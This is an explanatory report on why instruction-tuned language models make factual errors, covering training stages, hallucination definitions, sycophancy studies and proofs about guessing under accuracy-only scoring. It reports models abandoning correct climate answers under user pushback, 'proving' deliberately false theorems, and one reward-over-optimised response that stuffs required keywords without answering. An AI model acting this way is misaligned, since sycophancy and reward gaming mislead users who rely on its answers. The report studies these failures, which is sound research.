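# Factual accuracy of instruction-tuned language models and the role of external tools

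## What is an instruction-tuned language model, and what counts as a factual error?

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. An instruction-tuned language model is one that developers have trained further to answer requests instead of just continuing them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Many people now use them to look things up, and the answers are fluent and often right. But training a model to answer questions does not by itself make the answers true, so developers increasingly connect models to calculators, code and search engines to make the answers more accurate.

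### From predicting text to answering questions

The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.9 to " Paris", a little to " a" or " located", almost nothing to " giraffe". Software picks a token from this distribution and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn such models into assistants, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single predictions:

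P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make −log P(x) as small as possible on the training text. If the next token in a document is " Paris" and the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model assigned it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. Nobody labels the text as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so if a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the formula raises the probability of " Sydney". But most pages get most capitals right, so a base model ends up with a great deal of correct information in its weights.

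A base model does not reliably answer questions. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, also named Bush, but it stopped after two sentences saying that he was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

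Developers turn a pretrained model into an instruction-tuned one in stages. In the broad sense, "instruction tuning" covers all of these stages, but Lambert uses the term only for the first and calls the whole series "post-training."

Instruction tuning starts with imitation. People (or, nowadays, other models) write good answers to a wide range of requests, and the base model trains on these with the same next-token penalty as before. The penalty usually skips the tokens of the request, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. This stage rewards closeness to the example answer, token by token. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). By Lambert's count, the 2024 Tülu 3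 recipe used around a million examples, mostly machine-written.

Next come human preferences. At OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. They fitted it so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

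σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

which means that a lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance of being the preferred answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards whatever scores well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. The thing this stage rewards is a prediction of what raters would like. Raters may well like true answers better, but truth gets in only through their judgement, and the signal is noisy: Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

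The newest stage replaces the raters with a program wherever a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, in which a checking function takes the place of the reward model. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short script extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it is 77. For programming tasks, the code has to pass a set of test cases. This method does reward correctness, but only in the final result, however the model reached it, and only on questions for which somebody can write a check.

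Training recipes in 2026 are longer than this. In several that Lambert describes, developers first train specialist versions of a model for separate domains, then train one final model on the specialists' guidance to combine their skills. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Developers still train the specialists with imitation and reinforcement learning.

### What a model can state unaided

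A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Most of it comes from pretraining. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) found that imitation training did not add to it in models of the Llama 2 generation. Researchers measure parametric knowledge by asking the model questions and supplying nothing else. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this "closed-book question answering", unlike the usual tests of the time, which either gave the model an article containing the answer or let it search for one.

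Knowledge of this sort can largely be separated from command of the language. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3% of the closed-book questions correctly, compared with 3.8% for the version trained on anonymised text.

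An external tool is a program outside the model, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine, whose output the model can read. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format (a tool call), and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's text.

### Factual errors and hallucinations

A factual error is a statement presented as fact that is false or contradicts the agreed reference answer. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with both the first practical telephone and the invention of the light bulb. The first claim is clearly wrong, because the telephone was Alexander Graham Bell's. Huang and colleagues also mark the second wrong because Edison improved on earlier designs, but a grader with a looser definition of "invented" might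 accept it, and any published error rate includes some judgments like this. Mistakes in calculation also count, such as another reply in the survey that reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

A factual error is defined by the statement, not by what happens inside the model. Ouyang and colleagues likewise measured whether a model's statements were true, because measuring its honesty would have meant comparing its outputs with what it "believes", which they could not observe.

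OpenAI uses "hallucination" for plausible but false statements, but earlier research on automatic summaries used the word differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counted anything in a summary that misrepresented the source document or had no basis in it, even if it was true. By that standard, the human-written reference summary in the paper's example contains a hallucination, because it gives the year 2016 and the article does not. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise treated hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, and used "factuality" for agreement with real-world facts.

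Chatbots often have no source document to be faithful to, so Huang and colleagues divide hallucination into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps this division, but *HalluLens* (2025) argues that it conflates hallucination with poor factuality. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) had already criticized the same confusion. In the broad sense that covers most of these uses, a hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

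The measured error rate depends on how a factual error is defined. Ouyang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT, against 41% for the older GPT-3. Those figures come from tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, so even a true statement would count as a hallucination if the input didn't contain it. They therefore measure something different from the rate of wrong answers to trivia questions.

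Faithfulness is agreement with the documents or tool results that the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article itself wrongly reported a rejection and the model repeated it, the summary would be faithful but contain a factual error. If the article covered only the vaccine's trials and the summary added that approval came in 2019, the addition would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the article supports it. It would mislead a reader checking what the article reported, though not one who only wants to know about the vaccine.

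Lucky guesses are another awkward case. OpenAI notes that a model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it answers "September 10" anyway. If the guess is right, there is no factual error, and a test that marks only right and wrong will count it as a success. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey with a formal definition, would still call the answer a hallucination, since nothing in the training data supports it. That seems fair, but the definition is very hard to apply from the outside because a grader sees only the date, not where it came from.

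### Abstention and calibration

The model could also have abstained by saying that it did not know. The questions a model fails to answer correctly therefore include abstentions as well as wrong answers. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

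gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini have nearly the same accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions), with o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated in words or implied by its probabilities, and the share of its answers that are correct. A model that puts 90% confidence on each of a hundred answers should get about ninety of them right; if it gets seventy, it is overconfident by twenty points. A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps across levels of confidence. Calibration has little to do with how much a model knows. *Knowledgeless Language Models* reports an error of 0.128 for ordinary models and 0.091 for models with almost no stored facts, when both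 answered questions with a passage supplied. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can safely decline a question in it, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how confident to be.

### What falls outside

Whether an invented detail counts as a factual error depends on context, and fiction written on request does not count. One of the sample prompts in Ouyang and colleagues asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, and the made-up events in such a story are not errors. Huang and colleagues describe a model that, when asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower, replied that construction had wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The tiger would be acceptable in the bear story, but in an answer to a factual question it is an invention that the reader has no reason to suspect.

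Opinions also don't count as factual errors. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers marked "hallucination" and "expresses opinion" separately, and Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two poems about a goldfish is better. A false factual claim within an opinion still counts as an error, such as a wrong release date in a film review.

Some questions have no settled answer because the information does not exist, experts disagree, or the question is ambiguous. Taking a side on such a question is not a factual error, because there is no agreed answer to contradict. If the model's answer includes the claim that the matter is settled, however, it contains a factual error, because that claim misstates the state of knowledge.

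Failing to follow an instruction is a separate fault from making a factual error. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replied that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but they classify it as a faithfulness hallucination.

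## How does following instructions differ from tracking the truth?

An answer follows an instruction if it does what the user asked. It tracks the truth if its content would change were the facts different. Suppose a user writes: "On what date did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? Use the format YYYY-MM-DD and add nothing else." Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, four days after its launch, and a model could answer in any of these ways:

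| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 1969-07-20 | 1969-07-16 |
| Does not follow it | "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and Armstrong stepped out a few hours later." | "Apollo 11 landed on 16 July 1969 and brought back samples of Moon rock." |

A program can check a date's format by looking for digits and hyphens in the right places, but checking whether the date is correct requires a reference source. Someone who needs the date is better off with a wordy sentence that gives the correct one than with a wrong date in the requested format.

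A model can also give a correct answer without tracking the truth. Suppose it agrees with whatever date the user proposes for the 1969 Moon landing. It answers correctly when the user proposes 20 July, but it would have said 21 July to a user who proposed that, because its answer depends on the user rather than on when the landing happened. Researchers can't change the date of the landing to see whether a model's answer would change with it. They can, however, change something that has no bearing on the facts, such as the user's opinion, and see whether the answer changes.

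### How IFBench checks an answer

The usual automatic tests of instruction following check the form of an answer. The best known, IFEval, has 25 kinds of constraint, and models with as few as two billion parameters soon scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had overfitted their models to those 25, so they built IFBench with 58 new ones. A response may have to stay within a word range, use a French word at every Nth position, include at least ten palindromes, or contain two statements for every question. A short Python function checks whether the response meets each constraint and returns a pass or a fail.

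The researchers made most test prompts by adding one or two constraints to a request that a real user had sent to a chatbot. People then checked that the constraints were compatible with the request. The test has 300 prompts. Strict scoring runs the function on the unaltered response, while loose scoring first removes things like an introductory line. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50%.

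If a request asks for a summary of the French Revolution in 100 to 120 words, the function counts the words. A summary that falsely says Napoleon stormed the Bastille still passes if it is 110 words long. Only a few of the 58 constraints involve facts, such as listing the European capitals north of 45 degrees in order of latitude. *LIFT* (2026), a newer benchmark, adds constraints on what a response must include, but a response can include the required content and still get it wrong.

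This is fine in a test of precision, but it matters when developers use the same functions as a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They print one response from a model that had over-optimized for the reward. The task was to calculate how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit (19.6 yuan, on the numbers given), in a response of at least 972 words with six highlighted sections and the words "interview", "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeatedly wrote those five words in bold and never answered the question.

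### Where the two standards conflict

When a request rests on a false premise, a model cannot both follow it and tell the truth. Jasper Dekoninck of ETH Zurich and his colleagues took 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, put a subtle error into each statement, and asked four models to prove the results. According to Britské listy's *Chatboty s umělou inteligencí jsou servilní* (2025), which relays a report in *Nature*, two of the models, both from 2025, produced a "proof" of the false statement at very different rates: 29% of the time for GPT-5 and 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. When the researchers told the models to check each statement before proving it, DeepSeek's rate fell by 34%. So in at least some of those cases, the model could find the error but had taken the user's word.

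The same thing happens outside mathematics. Zimo's *Umjetna inteligencija previše se slaže s nama, evo zašto je to opasno* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five models to write messages persuading people to switch from one medicine to an identical one. Compliance varied by model and reached as high as 100%.

Chatbots that refuse less often can also spread more falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news with three kinds of prompt: neutral ones, ones that assume the claim is true, and ones meant to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that the leading chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% (beSpacific, *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*). NewsGuard considered the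 greater readiness to answer a key factor in the rise. These figures combine all three kinds of prompt, so they do not isolate the effect of a false premise.

A required format can rule out an accurate answer even when the question is sound. One IFBench constraint makes the model pick from a list of options and forbids any explanation. If a user asks "Did Homer write the Iliad? Answer yes or no", both "yes" and "no" comply, but the more accurate reply, that scholars disagree, would break the constraint. The format also hides confidence, because a model that gives "yes" a 55% probability writes the same word as one that gives it 99%. Another IFBench prompt asks for the start dates of all Napoleon's battles as full dates with no explanation, so the model can't mention that a date is uncertain. When the user controls the format, an easy fix is to add "unsure" to the options.

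Users can also dispute a correct answer. A model that gives way is sycophantic, meaning that it changes or shapes its answer to agree with the user, against the evidence. University College London tested this for UNESCO in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report launched in November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit. Models answered about 90% of neutral questions on climate science correctly. The researchers then had 15 models assess common misconceptions, including the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian account of the study, the user's claimed identity as a climatologist, policy adviser or climate sceptic made no difference by itself. But all 15 models gave way more often when the user objected confidently and offered counterarguments over several rounds. IBTimes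 UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

News reports disagree about what another of the study's figures means. IBTimes UK says that when models switched to a wrong answer, they did so at the first mild objection eight times out of ten. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models moved away from the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. This second claim is much stronger, and it doesn't fit the other numbers. A model that starts with 90 correct answers in 100 and abandons eight in ten of them loses 72 points, not 31 to 35. If the 90% baseline applies to this experiment, the models kept a little over six in ten of their correct answers. That is still a poor result, since the first objection was only a remark that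 the answer didn't seem right.

The UCL researchers also varied the language of the question, another factor that doesn't affect the correct answer. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, and according to the Russian account, the same model answered almost half the questions differently in different languages. When asked how two climate policies would work together, the models gave the kind of answer requested, but they scored 33.8% against a climate simulator, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

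A test that challenges only correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind, but a model that tracks the truth should give way when the user is right. *SycEval*, a 2025 study of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, challenged both right and wrong answers in mathematics and medicine. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"*, reports that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of interactions. That total includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected itself, so it is not an error rate. More worryingly, the models responded to the appearance of evidence. Objections with citations did most to turn right answers into wrong ones, while bare statements that the model was wrong did most to turn wrong answers into right ones.

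### What instruction tuning changes

A base model might be just as easy to mislead, in which case instruction tuning would not be to blame. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared the base and tuned versions of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 can easily answer. Each model first answered closed-book, and then again with a paragraph that argued for one particular wrong option. Their measure is the misinformation susceptibility rate:

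MSR = (questions answered correctly at first, then with the planted option) ÷ (questions answered correctly at first) × 100

If a model answers 1,000 questions correctly unaided and then picks the planted option on 400 of them, its rate is 40%. The rate excludes questions the model could not answer unaided.

The researchers put the false paragraph in the same message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a separate message that appeared to come from the model. All four base models were most susceptible when the paragraph seemed to be their own. After tuning, all except Qwen2.5 were most susceptible when it came in a separate user message.

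This is decent evidence that tuning shifts a model's reliance towards the user, but weaker evidence that it makes models more gullible overall, because the argument depends on how the three placements rank within each model. Base models also have no chat format, so the researchers had to invent labels for the speakers.

Han and colleagues partly measured obedience to instructions. Their prompt asked for the correct answer "based on the document", required the model to choose an option, and forbade explanations, so a model that suspected the document was wrong had no permitted way to say so. The researchers then added a sentence telling models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On one set of questions, this cut GPT-4o's average rate by 69.1 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1, but it barely affected the small open models. Apparently, GPT-4o could recognise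 many of the false documents but had followed them because of the prompt's wording.

Tuning can also make a model less faithful to a text it is supposed to use. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model from Meta, to answer questions from passages and summarise articles. They then trained it on general instruction data, excluding examples that came with a source text. GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But its faithfulness, which a separate model scored by judging whether the source supported its output, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks where it had to write its own sentences. The drop was small on tasks where it had to copy the answer from a passage.

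That result is odd, because the prompts for these tasks included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages. A model that had become better at following instructions in general should have followed that one too. Longer answers explain some of the drop in faithfulness, because models learn from chat data to write more, and the long answers lost the most faithfulness, but the short answers lost a lot as well.

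Training in the opposite order also hurt performance. When Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on the passage-based tasks, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. In a smaller sample, the score fell by 36.8%, or by 22.0% when they kept only answers that had not grown by more than ten tokens.

The trade-off doesn't look inevitable. Wu and colleagues also had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored them for faithfulness and instruction following, and trained the model on the best. This raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing the two kinds of data, and instruction following held up. All of these results are for small models from 2023, and a faithful answer can still be false. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a perfectly faithful model would have had the worst score, because it would have accepted every false paragraph.

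Human raters may not notice when a model gains style without gaining knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues studied open models trained to imitate stronger commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and adherence to instructions much more than their factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals despite clear differences in ability, probably because raters can judge tone, structure and relevance on a first reading but have to look up a date or a dosage to check it.

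### Does perfect compliance include truth?

The distinction between following instructions and tracking the truth is arguably artificial, because a model that followed instructions perfectly would be truthful whenever the user wanted the truth. Someone who asks when Apollo 11 landed wants the real date, so a model that gives the launch date has not done what the user asked. This argument seems right as a claim about what people mean. It even covers most false premises, since a person who asks for a proof would presumably want to know if the theorem is false.

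Developers cannot train on what people mean, so they train on a score that reflects only what a rater or a program can detect. If a rater doesn't know whether Apollo 11 landed on 16 or 20 July, the two dates earn the same reward and the better-written answer scores higher. Agreement is easy to detect, and people like it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain describes research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic systems even though these made them less likely to correct their own mistakes. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author on the climate report, blames such incentives for what she calls a design flaw. Her explanation is plausible, but the experiment with 15 models measured the behaviour without testing its cause.

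Automatic checks close the gap where somebody already has the right answer. In Lambert's prime-number example, a response earns its reward only if it ends in 77, however persuasive the rest of it is. But the script ignores any false statement on the way to 77. It also takes the question for granted. A model that trains only on sound problems gets no practice at rejecting faulty ones, which may be part of the reason that strong models "proved" Dekoninck's false theorems. (Such scoring can also reward guessing, a problem that the next section takes up.)

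IFBench's functions are also automatic and just as exact, but they mostly test form, not truth. Checking constraints alone was too narrow to prevent responses like the flower-shop one, so Pyatkin and colleagues brought back a reward model, which predicts what raters would like. A response that met its constraints gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, while the IFBench score fell back to 30.

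### Truthfulness and honesty

A model that abandons a correct answer has said something untrue, but it has not necessarily lied. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that Apollo 11 landed on 16 July is honest but wrong, because it landed on 20 July. If they believed the wrong date but said "20 July" to mislead a rival, they would be dishonest even though their statement was true.

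The test of honesty is hard to apply to a language model because different internal causes can produce the same transcript. When a model drops its correct answer about carbon dioxide after one objection, it may still represent the right answer internally and be writing what pleases the user, or the objection may have changed whatever in the model functions as a belief. Dekoninck favours something like the second explanation for his theorems, where he thinks the models just assumed that the user was right.

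In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues therefore propose standards of truthfulness that do not require knowing what a system believes. They focus on "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. An outsider can apply that standard using evidence of the system's capabilities. Han and colleagues' susceptibility rate comes close to providing this evidence, because it counts only errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly.

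## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

The models in Han and colleagues' experiment had the right answer and gave it up. Models also state falsehoods when nobody has misled them, because they lack a fact and make one up. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

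"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining makes a model invent facts, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages developers from training it to stop. Four researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology released the preprint in September 2025 and published the final article in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model makes mistakes even when its training text contains no errors. Models also repeat false claims from the web.

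The proof covers only plausible texts, which are either valid (V) or errors (E). A text with any falsehood is an error, and "I don't know" is valid. A base model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is the chance that a text it generates is an error.

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a yes-or-no task that they call "is-it-valid". Half of the items in this task are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: it accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items it misclassifies, then

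err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears in both ways a model can fail the test. The model may accept an error because it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. The model may also reject valid texts that make up, say, 30% of real text and hence 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of what it generates will also be texts to which it gives such low probabilities. Hardly any of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 30% therefore consists of errors, which is twice the 15% of the test that the model got wrong.

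The term |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones, is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For true-or-false questions the ratio is large, so the inequality is of little use.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| and how often such texts occur in the real data. A small δ is a weaker requirement than the calibration described earlier in this report, since it applies at a single threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small. If we multiply all the above-threshold probabilities by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, δ is how steeply the training penalty changes as s moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the penalty, so training still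 has an easy improvement to make.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

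A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated if the training text normally gives a date at that point. In that case, δ is close to 1 and the inequality allows an error rate of zero.

### Facts seen once

Turning this into an error rate for birthdays in general requires an estimate of how often a model will be asked about someone whose birthday was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this by counting the facts that occur exactly once in that text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

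Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So a new mention from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. This works because training did not use them, so the trained model cannot depend on them. Against random dates, the is-it-valid classifier is wrong half the time on average, whatever the model does. Doubling one half gives one, so a calibrated model errs on nearly all of the missing birthdays it would have to answer, and its overall error rate is about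 20%.

The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the second term costs about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on N. With a billion examples it also costs half a point, and 20% of facts seen once means an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples it costs almost 12 points, and the guarantee drops below 8%. So the usual short version, that 20% of birthdays seen once means at least 20% errors, is a fair approximation only for a very large corpus.

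The facts seen once need not be the ones that the model gets wrong. To show that the bound is close to the best possible, the supplement describes an algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and picks dates at random for everyone else. All its errors concern people it has never seen, and it still errs at a rate close to sr. (A real network may also forget a fact it saw once, which would add further errors.)

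Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem by itself, because a calibrated model learns to produce the phrase only as often as it appears in similar contexts. If obituaries always give a date, the model will too, even for people whose obituaries were not in its training text.

Country capitals are different because nearly every one appears many times in the training data. The share seen only once is about zero, so the lower bound on the error rate is also about zero, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling is easier still because it has patterns, so a classifier that has seen enough English can reject "Greatings" without a list of misspellings. OpenAI compares this with labeling pet photos, where an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday.

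Some errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task, not because it lacks a fact. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, according to OpenAI's preprint. Models process text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out one letter at a time and found the single D. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so across the two sentences the model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" more than half the time.

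Invented book and article references are harder to explain. Publications tend to be listed in many places, such as personal pages, CVs and publication servers, so few should be facts seen once, yet references have been a well-known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That may well be right, but then the share of facts seen once gives only a minimum rate of hallucination, and familiar errors such as invented references add to it. As evidence for the minimum, they cite a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns, which largely supports the relationship between errors, facts seen once and calibration.

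### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bound applies to calibrated models, and instruction-tuned models don't have to be calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Losing calibration sounds like a defect, but it also frees a model to say "I don't know" far more often than its training text did. OpenAI's preprint therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. (Strictly, a base model could also escape by matching the distribution of true text perfectly, but that would take a prohibitive amount of data.)

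Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, had reached a much broader conclusion. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an output, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it returns the wrong output for at least one input.

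The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It numbers all the models, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and numbers all possible questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. A stronger version defines the correct answer to question 7 as something that none of models 0 to 7 would say, and likewise for every other question. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on all of the infinitely many questions after it.

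The argument holds for any architecture and any training data because it defines the correct answers so that every model gets some of them wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. The result proves that no model can solve every computable problem, but not that a model must be wrong about anyone's birthday or any other question a user is likely to ask.

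Xu and colleagues' definition also makes no exception for abstention. OpenAI's counterexample is a program with a database of questions and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers everything else with "I don't know". This program never states a falsehood, but under Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates whenever it answers "I don't know" and the correct output is something else. Both proofs can be correct because they define hallucination differently, and OpenAI's usage seems more sensible for a person who wants to avoid being misled.

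Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. They prove that, even when questions can have many acceptable answers, there is some assignment of acceptable answers under which every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. But they point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose a model is wrong on every question longer than a million characters and right on all the others. It fails on infinitely many questions, but if only one user in a billion asks such a question, the errors hardly matter in practice. They prove that suitable training can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

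Suzuki and colleagues' result requires "enough good data", which is a demanding condition. A birthday that no document mentions is a gap in the data, and they say that a mismatch between the training data and the real world is outside their scope. Their result therefore answers Xu and colleagues but does not address the argument about facts seen once. When a real chatbot invents a date, the likely cause is missing data or a failure to abstain, and the diagonal argument is irrelevant.

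### Why scoring rewards a guess

Many tuned models answer even when they are free to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and, on each, its best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If it guesses every time, it can expect 20 points, along with 80 false statements. If it abstains every time, it gets zero. In general, a guess with a probability p of being right is worth

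p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

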